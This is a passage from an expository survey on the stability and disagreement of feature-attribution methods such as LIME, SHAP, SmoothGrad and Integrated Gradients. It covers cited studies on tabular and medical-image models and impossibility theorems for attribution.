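For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, a separation of 0.9 means the average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In the earlier example of LIME with 1,000 altered copies, the standard error was 0.019, so two scores have to differ by about 0.05. If all scores lie between 0 and 0.4, at most eight can all be that far from one another. So all seven columns of a table could have a reliable rank, but most of an image's 50 superpixels could not. Conti and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations,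 where $k$ fell as they added features within a fixed range.

Images have this disadvantage because of their number of features rather than anything visual, so a table with 50 columns would have it too. Conti and colleagues tested only tables, but the repeated LIME runs on scanned documents fit this pattern, since a grid of 16 squares gave a far more repeatable ranking than the default superpixels.

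On two of Conti and colleagues' four tables, SHAP returned nearly identical scores in every run. When the methods explained a random forest on a table of heart patients, SHAP's reliable list was at least as long as LIME's for 74 per cent of patients, while LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's for 36 per cent. Conti and colleagues stress that a short list does not mean the scores are unfaithful on average. A perfectly repeatable score can also be unfaithful. Fixing LIME's random seed, for example, makes its scores repeatable but hides the noise without reducing it.

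Giving the same scores on repeated runs is also different from giving similar scores to similar inputs. Khan and colleagues used four tables to measure how often similar rows receive similar scores. LIME did better than SHAP on all four with a neural network, but SHAP did better on three with logistic regression. The measure depends on the scale of the scores, so part of the difference may come from LIME and SHAP using different scales.

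### After fine-tuning

Hospitals often start from a network trained on everyday photographs and adapt it to medical images. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) tracked the heat maps of three networks through this process. The networks sorted chest X-rays into normal lungs and four kinds of abnormality. At first only the last layer was trained on the X-rays, and then fine-tuning adjusted the whole network.

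Elangovan and Ting took 2,430 X-rays that every network classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, and compared the maps from the two stages. They made the maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM that combine the gradients in different ways. To measure overlap, they divided the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in either.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
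|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

A radiologist could see the highlighted area move while the correct diagnosis stayed the same. Elangovan and Ting emphasise that InceptionV3's explanations are the most stable by one method and DenseNet201's by the other. They conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method.

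The conclusion is sensible, but the reversal is weak evidence for it. The averages give rare diagnoses more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 53 per cent of the result but 4 per cent of the test images. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM comes entirely from tuberculosis. Without the weighting, the lead shrinks to 0.02, which is negligible by the standard in the paper's appendix. The low overlap for ResNet50V2 under both methods is stronger evidence for the conclusion.

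Fine-tuning is also not a small change. InceptionV3's F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.97, so it had probably learned to use different signs of disease, and a faithful map had to change too. Retraining the finished network with a new random seed would be a fairer test of stability. The same question arises for tabular models. If income and savings are correlated, retraining a bank's model can shift weight from one to the other while barely changing its predictions, and the bars showing each feature's importance will shift too.

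### Smoothing and its price

The most common remedy is to average explanations over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. In the earlier model, the score rises with savings up to one unit and then stays flat, so the gradient is 1 for an applicant with savings of 0.9 and 0 for one with 1.1. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the averaged gradients are 0.69 and 0.31; with a standard deviation of 1, they are 0.54 and 0.46.

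Smoothing makes the explanations more stable but less accurate for each applicant. More savings would not help the applicant who has 1.1, yet her smoothed score is 0.31. As the noise increases, all applicants end up with nearly the same score. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes the extreme case, where minimising sensitivity alone produces a constant, trivial explanation.

Smoothing can nevertheless make an explanation more faithful by some measures. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports that moderate smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most cases. A theorem from Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, shows why. They studied a simplified LIME that adds normally distributed noise to the input and fits a straight line to the outputs. With enough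 samples, it returns exactly the SmoothGrad scores:

$$a = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\operatorname{cov}\big(z, f(z)\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

These scores are the weights of the best-fitting line, so no other list of scores predicts the effect of random changes of that size with a smaller average squared error. The score of 0.31 is inaccurate for a slight increase in savings, but it is the best single number for changes of around 0.2 in either direction. Smoothing therefore makes the explanation less faithful at the input but more faithful across its neighbourhood, and the analyst has to choose the neighbourhood's size.

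Taking the median of the noisy maps has a similar drawback. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) finds that using the median slightly lowers some methods' results on the usual deletion and insertion tests, but clearly raises them on versions of those tests designed to reward robust features. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) proposes making the trade-off explicit by computing explanations that optimise a stated balance of faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and simplicity.

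Researchers report very large gains in stability from newer methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, from November 2026, reports worst-case stability on ImageNet about 90 times better on average than the next-best method's. A map that never changed would be even more stable, so such gains are useful only if the maps stay faithful to the model.

### Steadier models and guaranteed limits

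The alternative is to train a less sensitive model. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) penalised large gradients during training to produce networks that resisted small changes to the input to different degrees. On ImageNet, the more resistant networks had gradient maps that looked more like the input photograph.

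For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest input with a different class is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. The classifier's gradient map is also $w$. For inputs of a given length, the distance is largest when $w$ points in the same direction as $x$, so greater stability under small changes goes with a gradient map that is more closely aligned with the picture.

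A map that resembles the picture is more plausible, though edge detectors produce such maps too. When a model is trained to be robust to small changes, the resemblance at least comes from its true gradient. However, this training usually lowers accuracy and, like any retraining, produces a different model.

Khan and colleagues tested the idea with SHAP, RISE and a method that removes one feature at a time. They trained the same network with no limit, a loose limit and a tight limit on how fast its output could change. All three methods gave steadier explanations as the limit became tighter. They also prove a bound for SHAP. If the outputs for nearby inputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them, including when features are missing, the SHAP scores never differ by more than

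$$2\sqrt{d}\,L \times \text{distance}$$

The factor is $5.3L$ for seven columns and $776L$ for a photograph's 150,528 values. It grows with $\sqrt{d}$ because the proof lets all $d$ scores move as far as possible at once. SHAP scores have to sum to the change in output, so they cannot all move that far in the same direction. The larger factor is therefore not further proof that explanations of images are less stable, and Khan and colleagues expect that the bound can be tightened.

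Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove a limit for SmoothGrad that does not depend on the number of features. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, the scores move by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance. (The constant appears to be too small. For the function $G|x|$ the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of up to $0.8\,G/\sigma$, but the absence of $d$ is correct.)

The limit holds for the exact average, but a program has to estimate that average from samples. For $d$ features, the paper's bound on the number of samples grows with $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad and with $d \ln d$ for the simplified LIME. If the bound may fail 5 per cent of the time and all else is equal, going from 7 to 150,528 features multiplies the number of samples by 3 for SmoothGrad and by about 65,000 for LIME. In the paper's experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bound.

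A certificate is a limit that holds for every possible small change, so no search can find a worse case. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) seeks certificates for heat maps by smoothing them with uniform noise. These certificates measure a change by its total length, which suits tables better than photographs. A certificate for all changes up to a length of 0.5 would cover a shift of 0.19 in each of seven columns at once. Spread over a photograph, the same length allows only 0.0013 per pixel value, a third of one grey level. Ghorbani and colleagues added noise 24 times as large.

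## Agreement between explanation methods

Testing an explanation for faithfulness takes work, so analysts often run a second method and check whether the two agree. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual system for comparing explanations of tabular models, calls agreement "a practical indicator of explanation robustness". If two methods agree, their explanation is probably right, because independent mistakes would rarely match. This reasoning fails if both methods share a source of error. It also fails if they measure different things, because two correct explanations can then differ.

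### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, since LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP returns shares of a total. They instead compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs.

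Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures of agreement. The table applies them to the loan applicant from the worked example. SHAP gives her −0.30 for income, +0.40 for debt and +0.10 for years in the job, while gradient times input gives 0.80, −0.40 and 0.50. All the rankings use the absolute values of the scores.

| Measure | What it counts | SHAP against gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
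| Feature agreement | Share of the top two features that both lists contain | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but only features in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but only features with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, with both position and sign matching | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two complete rankings, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both put in the same order | 1/3 |

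The plain gradient also has a rank correlation of −0.5 with each of these methods. That is the lowest average correlation three rankings can have, because if two are exact opposites, the third cannot oppose both. Yet none of the three is wrong, as the worked example showed.

### From seven columns to photographs

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) on four data sets. Two were tabular. One came from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and their models learned to reproduce its ratings from seven columns. The other, German Credit, has 20 columns about 1,000 loan applicants. The third data set was news stories. For images, they explained the predictions of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet for 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC.

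| Data | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 7 columns | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants |
| German Credit | 20 columns | Stronger disagreement than on COMPAS |
| News stories | About 44 words | Rank agreement mostly below 0.1 |
| Photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP | Outlined regions | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Pixels | Rank correlation 0.001 |

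Some of the increase in disagreement from COMPAS to the news stories comes from the larger number of features. Two random rankings of $d$ features put the same feature in a given position with probability $1/d$, so chance alone gives a rank agreement of 0.14 with 7 columns, 0.05 with 20 and 0.02 with 44 words. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the larger number of possible rankings may explain the difference between the two tables. Feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 on COMPAS, because they compared the top five of its seven columns and any two such lists share at least three.

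The photographs produced both the highest and the lowest correlation. LIME and KernelSHAP hide the same regions, fit the same kind of linear model and differ mainly in how much weight they give each altered copy. The regions also made agreement easier, because people had outlined the objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs by hand, and many of the photographs contain only one or two outlined objects and a background. With two regions and equally weighted copies, LIME's scores are exactly the Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that either method is right, and it may not hold when a photograph is divided into 50 superpixels.

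Two perfect pixel methods could produce the figure of 0.001, so it doesn't prove that either method returns noise. In a linear model with weights $w_i$ and a baseline of zero, SmoothGrad returns $w_i$ and Integrated Gradients returns $w_i x_i$. Image networks usually take colour values with the average subtracted, so $x_i$ is positive for some pixels and negative for others. If the sign of $x_i$ is independent of $w_i$, a pixel with a large positive $w_i$ is as likely to rank near the bottom under Integrated Gradients as near the top. The expected rank correlation between the two methods' signed scores is then zero.

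The same mismatch looks different on a small table. With seven columns, the correlation between two unrelated rankings is typically about 0.4 above or below zero, so it is clearly positive for some defendants and clearly negative for others. With 50,176 pixels, the typical distance from zero would be 0.004 if the pixels were independent, and averaging over many photographs shrinks it further. On COMPAS, too, Krishna and colleagues found that SmoothGrad disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The methods group by whether they measure sensitivity or contribution, a difference that isn't specific to images.

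Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of bar charts for COMPAS defendants and asked which chart they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that the chart matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

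### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more principled account. They prove that eight common methods all do the same thing: they replace the model $f$ with a linear model $g$ that imitates it near the input $x_0$. In their notation,

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

where $\xi$ is a random change to the input and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ after that change. The methods differ in the changes they consider, which form the neighbourhood, and in whether $g$ has to match the model's output or its slope.

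| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random noise | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a chosen size | Slope |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slope |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| Occlusion | One feature hidden at a time | Output |
| LIME | Random sets of features hidden, mostly small sets | Output |
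| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features hidden, with Shapley weights | Output |

The eighth method is the simplified LIME that returns the same scores as SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, which produce some of the most popular heat maps, don't fit the scheme.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the largest error that even the best linear model must make somewhere:

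$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

No matter how well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood. This is because every linear model has an error at least this large at its worst input, and the other neighbourhood only has to include that input.

In the loan example, the score rises with savings up to one unit and then stays flat. For an applicant with savings of 2, a flat line at 1 matches the score exactly between 1 and 3, but it is wrong by 1 at savings of 0. The single line with the smallest maximum error from 0 to 3 is $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{x}{3}$, which is wrong by a third at 0, 1 and 3. An explanation with one number for savings therefore has to be wrong somewhere in that range. Which errors matter depends on whether the applicant wants to know about small changes in savings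 or about having none.

The theorem doesn't show that two sensible neighbourhoods must conflict, since the bad neighbourhood can lie far from anything the analyst cares about. It also doesn't explain the disagreement over the three-column loan. That model is linear, so $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem doesn't establish any conflict. Han and colleagues treat linear models separately and show that the methods that add noise return the weights, while the methods that scale or hide features return the weights multiplied by the input.

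"Which Explanation Should I Choose?" recommends methods that recover the model itself whenever the model is simple enough. For continuous data, that means the gradient or SmoothGrad. This advice suits questions about sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, but not questions about how much each input contributed to the output.

Faithfulness tests don't provide a neutral way to choose between conflicting explanations either, because their results can depend on how they alter the input. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 columns of national statistics, then altered the columns that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is faithful. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test set columns to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad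 did best when it added noise.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright repeat the COMPAS comparison and again find that the rankings disagree. They attribute this mainly to what each method measures and the baseline it uses, not to differences in quality. When they compared scores across defendants one column at a time, the methods that measure contribution agreed closely.

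The loan model shows how this is possible. Gradient times input gives income a score of $0.02 \times \text{income}$, and SHAP gives it $0.02 \times (\text{income} - 55)$. The SHAP score is always 1.10 lower, so the two scores are perfectly correlated across applicants, and both methods agree on which applicants income mattered most for. But the baseline shifts each column's score by a different amount, which can reverse the ranking of columns for a single applicant, so the methods may disagree on which column mattered most for that applicant.

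### Mammograms, X-rays and newer networks

Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, measured how closely LIME, RISE and SHAP agreed on mammograms. They trained a small convolutional network to tell benign from malignant tumours, and it classified 96 per cent of the 56 test images correctly. For each image, they counted the pixels in LIME's six most important regions and selected the same number of top pixels from RISE and SHAP. On average, LIME and RISE shared 28 per cent of these pixels, LIME and SHAP 25 per cent, and RISE and SHAP 22 per cent. All three methods shared only 9 per cent.

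The size of the selected area affects how low these figures are, because larger areas overlap more by chance. If the six regions covered a tenth of the image, unrelated maps would share 10 per cent of their selected pixels, and if they covered a quarter, 25 per cent. The pixel rankings from LIME and SHAP, which both score whole regions, had a weak but significant correlation of 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1 (Kendall's tau). RISE's correlation with each of them was below 0.01.

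Two radiologists rated the explanations of ten images from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). No explanation received a 3. Only one radiologist's ratings support Rafferty and colleagues' conclusion that RISE did best. That radiologist's average scores were 1.1 for RISE, 0.6 for SHAP and 0.4 for LIME, while the other's were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. The ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed to the radiologists, not how faithful they were to the model.

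The three methods did agree on a few mammograms, usually of irregularly shaped breasts, where all of them highlighted the black background. Rafferty and colleagues count this as a failure of the explanations. But three faithful methods would also highlight the background if the network relied on the outline of the breast, and high accuracy on 56 images doesn't rule that out. Placing the same tissue in a different outline and running the network again would test this directly.

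Agreement on medical images can be higher than this. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on small crops from blood smears. They kept the top quarter of the pixels in each map. For an average pair of maps, the shared area was 58 per cent of the combined area, so each map shared roughly 73 per cent of its highlighted pixels with the other, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The overlap is probably this high because a crop usually shows one parasite and little else, so the methods have few other places to highlight. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) reports consistently low overlap between the top pixels of the same three methods on whole chest X-rays.

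Agreement also depends on the type of network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, made saliency maps for a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from three sites. For each map, they divided the share of importance that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image, then correlated these ratios between pairs of methods. A range that appears twice in a column covers both pairs together.

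| Pair of methods | DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

A majority vote would favor Grad-CAM and SHAP on the convolutional network and LIME and SHAP on the transformer. Even the high correlations prove little about the maps, because a map that highlights the left lung and one that highlights the right can get the same number. Past performance doesn't show which method to trust either. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks and found that rankings established on convolutional networks often did not hold for transformers.

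### When the methods agree and are wrong

Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and SHAP all miss the black cat on the white sofa when they share a black baseline. The plain gradient gives the cat a score, but it is outnumbered four to one. Agreement was also misleading in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, where all five methods highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been useful in training.

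Explanation methods with similar designs tend to agree, so a majority among methods partly reflects how many of them share a design. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) reports that, on a language model that classifies medical abstracts, agreement was highest between SHAP and LIME, which both alter the input, and between two methods that both use gradients. Adding KernelSHAP to an analysis that already includes LIME therefore provides less new evidence than adding a gradient method would. But the gradient method may measure something different from LIME, in which case disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

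Sarpong and Commey consider disagreement informative only when the methods use the same definition of a missing feature, the same baseline and the same kind of altered inputs. Any remaining difference must then come from sampling or approximation. An analyst can find this error for the seven-column loan table by calculating exact Shapley values, but can't calculate them for 50 superpixels or for a neural network trained on 50 columns.

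Bitew and colleagues present some evidence that consensus between explanation methods is useful. They counted a method as supporting a prediction if its map overlapped sufficiently with the box that annotators had drawn around the parasite. Their malaria classifier was 73.8 per cent accurate on crops where no method supported the prediction and 89.5 per cent accurate where all three did. On 60 held-out images, predictions with at least two supporting methods were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest. These results concern the methods' agreement with annotators more than their agreement with each other, and the test works only if someone has already located the parasite.

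The size of the parasite may also explain part of the increase. Each map highlighted a quarter of the crop, and the area it shared with the box had to be at least half of their combined area, so a box that filled more than half of the crop or less than an eighth could never qualify. If parasites that are very large or very small relative to the crop are harder to classify, accuracy would rise with support even if the maps contained no information about the classifier.

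### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. During training, they reward a network both for correct predictions and for agreement between its gradient $a$ and its Integrated Gradients scores $b$:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(a,b) + (1-\mu)\, p(a,b)\big]$$

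Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, $s$ is the rank correlation, $p$ is the ordinary correlation of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, but training minimises $L$, so a plus would reward disagreement.)

The tests of this idea used three tables with six or seven columns. On California house prices, the share of column pairs that the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement also improved between methods not used in training, from 56 to 79 per cent for SmoothGrad and LIME. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on a table of electricity prices, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three tables.

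To check whether consensus training had made the explanations meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data. LIME placed at least one of these columns in its top five for 11.8 per cent of the electricity rows before the training and 9.1 per cent after. For SmoothGrad on a bank's marketing data, the share fell from 43.1 per cent to under 1 per cent. The explanations evidently still separate useless columns from useful ones, but the test doesn't check whether they rank the useful columns correctly.

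The training works at least partly by making the network more like a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement hardly improved, so linearity can't be the only reason the training works.

They claim that agreement makes an analyst's choice of method matter less, not that it makes a model easier to interpret. They also leave open whether people would make better decisions with such models. Retraining a model also doesn't reduce the conflict between explanations of the old model's decisions.

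## What no attribution method can guarantee

A better attribution method may not settle the disagreements between today's methods. Some failures follow from properties that researchers deliberately build into their methods, so any new algorithm with the same properties would fail too. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves the best-known result of this kind. The result covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and a single column of data can show how it works.

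### One score for two opposite models

Suppose a model has one feature, savings, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant at $x = 1$. Compare two possible models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

The models $f$ and $g$ both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Completeness requires the scores to sum to this change, and there is only one score, so savings get a score of 1 under both models. But $f$ is still rising at $x = 1$, while $g$ peaks at $x = 0.75$ and then falls.

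| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the applicant, $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at $x = 1$ | 1 | −1 |
| Output if savings rise to 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

If an applicant read the bar as advice to save more, she would be right about $f$ but wrong about $g$. The bar correctly shows that her savings contributed 1 to the output compared with having none, but advice requires knowing how sensitive the output is to changes in her savings from their current level.

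A score of zero can also mislead an auditor into thinking that a model ignores savings. The model $4x(1-x)$ outputs 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so savings gets a score of 0, yet near $x = 1$ the model's output changes four times as fast as that of $f$.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the familiar rule that the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that explanations add up when models do. The proof needs it only for models that are sums of one-feature functions, $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, where each feature's score comes from its own function alone. Completeness then fixes that score:

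$$a_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[g_i(X'_i)\big]$$

where $X'$ is drawn from the baseline. The formula contains the function's value at $x_i$ and its average over the baseline, but nothing about its slope at $x_i$.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the user's question as a hypothesis test. In the savings example, one hypothesis is that a small increase in savings raises the output, and the other is that it lowers the output. A decision rule receives only the scores and picks an answer, possibly with some randomness. Let $r_{\text{rise}}$ be the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models whose output rises, and $r_{\text{fall}}$ its lowest chance among all models whose output falls. For a rich enough class of models,

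$$r_{\text{rise}} + r_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

In the worst case, no rule based on the scores can do better than flipping a coin, which achieves ½ + ½, or always answering "rise", which achieves 1 + 0.

The proof generalises the example to any model whose output rises near the applicant. We can change the model's function for savings so that it falls there instead, then adjust the function between the baseline and the applicant until the total change is the same as before. The original and altered models then have the same score for every feature, so the rule gives the answer "rise" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is therefore right with probability $p$ on the original and $1 - p$ on the altered model.

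The argument also applies to other questions about small changes, such as whether the model responds to a suspected spurious feature at all, or what a rejected applicant could change to be approved. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient gives the right direction for both $f$ and $g$. But a function can turn just beyond $x$, and the gradient at $x$ doesn't show how far away the turn is.

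*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) identifies related limits for explanations of tabular models. It defines an explanation as informative only if it narrows the ways the model could behave beyond what the prediction already shows. This requirement is stricter than faithfulness, because a tautology can be perfectly faithful and still useless. The gradient of a decision tree is also uninformative.

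### Which models are rich enough

The bent function doesn't have to be exotic. The function

$$3\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 0.5)$$

also runs from 0 to 1 and is falling at $x = 1$, and a neural network with two hidden units can compute it. Any ordinary network trained on the seven-column loan table is therefore rich enough.

In a linear model, a feature's weight can be calculated from its attribution. If income contributed −0.30 to a loan applicant's score and her income is 15 units below the average, the weight must be −0.30 / −15 = 0.02. If the model isn't linear but its output can only rise with savings, and the baseline is a single value, the attribution for savings can't give the wrong direction, though it may not show that the curve has flattened out. A bank can impose such a rule during training. No similar rule makes sense for a pixel, because a brighter pixel doesn't always make a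 picture look more like a dog.

Yes-or-no columns are another partial exception. If the baseline is "no" and the applicant has "yes", there are no values in between where the function could bend. In a model that adds up a separate contribution from each column, the column's score is exactly the effect of switching the answer.

Even for a yes-or-no feature, a Shapley value of 0 doesn't guarantee that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged, because features can interact. Suppose a fraud detector outputs 1 when exactly one of an applicant's address and phone number is foreign, and 0 otherwise. If both are foreign, the output is 0, the same as for a baseline applicant whose address and phone number are both domestic. Whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1, and the other lowers it by 1, so each has an average contribution, or Shapley value, of 0. But changing either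 one alone would raise the output to 1. Heat maps that score superpixels have the same problem, because hiding or showing a superpixel is also a yes-or-no change.

### How far away the baseline is

The theorem also requires the baseline to be far enough from the input. If the baseline in the example moves from 0 to 0.9, savings scores 0.10 under $f$ and −0.08 under $g$, and both signs are correct. When the baseline is close to the input, the score measures how the model's output responds to a small change in the input.

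A real applicant is often far from the average applicant in the columns with the largest attributions, though she may be close in others, such as 5 years in the job against an average of 4. A black image is far from a photograph in nearly every pixel.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a typical model may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse an average over models, which requires an assumption about which models are likely. A toy calculation shows what such an assumption does. Divide the distance from baseline to input into $k$ equal stretches, draw the model's slope in each one independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, and let a small change in the input follow the last slope. If the input lies above the baseline, the sign of the score matches the direction of the small change with probability

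$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

| Stretches between baseline and input | Chance that the sign is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 16 | 58% |
| 100 | 53% |

With one stretch the model is a straight line, and with 100 the score is barely better than random guessing. If an image network changes direction more often between a black image and a photograph than a loan model does between two incomes, its scores will reveal less about the effect of small input changes. The theorem doesn't show whether image networks do change direction more often.

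In real tables, some columns have a steady effect, while others have a symmetric effect or matter only in combination. *φ-Table* (2025) describes tests on an artificial table that had both kinds of column and a known formula. A simple linear summary recovered the signs of the steady columns without error. Many other columns that SHAP ranked as important had no clear direction, so a long bar in a chart of average importance doesn't mean that a higher value is better or worse.

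### Results on trained models

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on models trained on eight data sets, some tabular and some of images. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show how often a rule correctly detects a behaviour against how often it raises a false alarm. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal line that guessing produces. The failure therefore also occurs in trained models, not only in functions built for a proof. The paper doesn't give one overall score for tables and another for images, so the experiments don't measure a gap between the two.

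Scores can also be informative about one kind of change but not another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features that a second network had extracted from a language model's internal activity. When an edit added emotional wording to a text, the scores identified the affected features with an accuracy of 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When an edit deleted such wording, the accuracy was only 0.520 and 0.509 in the two tests. The study covers one model and one task, but it gives a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a feature has no effect.

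The proof for SHAP in the preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers only marginal SHAP, which replaces missing values with random picks. Conditional SHAP, which uses matched picks, can credit a column the model never uses. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the sign of this credit can depend entirely on the data. In the earlier example with two normally distributed columns, the unused column received $\rho x_2/2$. At $x_2 = 1$, its score is +0.25 if the columns' correlation is 0.5 and −0.25 if it is −0.5, although the model is the same.

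### Testing the change directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on inputs that test it. They argue that once the task is clear, simple repeated runs can outperform many complex attribution methods. One extra run, with income at 45 instead of 40, shows the loan applicant that earning 5,000 dollars more would raise her score from 0.90 to 1.00. One run at $x = 1.1$ also distinguishes $f$ from $g$, which their SHAP scores cannot do.

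Trying ten other values for each of seven columns, one column at a time, takes 70 runs. Trying every combination of those values takes 10 million runs, or nearly three hours at 1,000 runs a second. No computer could try every combination of pixel values in an image, but many questions don't require it. For example, an analyst may want to estimate how often a certain kind of random change alters the prediction. By a standard statistical bound, 738 random trials are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, whether the model has 7 input features or 150,528.

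The harder part with images is deciding which change to test. In a table, a column's name already suggests one, such as a higher income or a smaller debt. A bank still has to decide whether income should rise alone or together with savings, but it can specify either version in a line of code. Changing a single pixel in a photograph is also easy, but it doesn't answer a useful question. To test whether the network relies on a dog's ears, someone has to decide whether to change their shape, change their colour or remove them. They also need a realistic picture of the result, or the network may react to the editing.

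Once someone has specified which change to test, testing an image network can take as little work as testing a loan model. In the watermark experiment, testing the networks on pictures where watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs exposed a shortcut that was hardly detectable from the heat maps.

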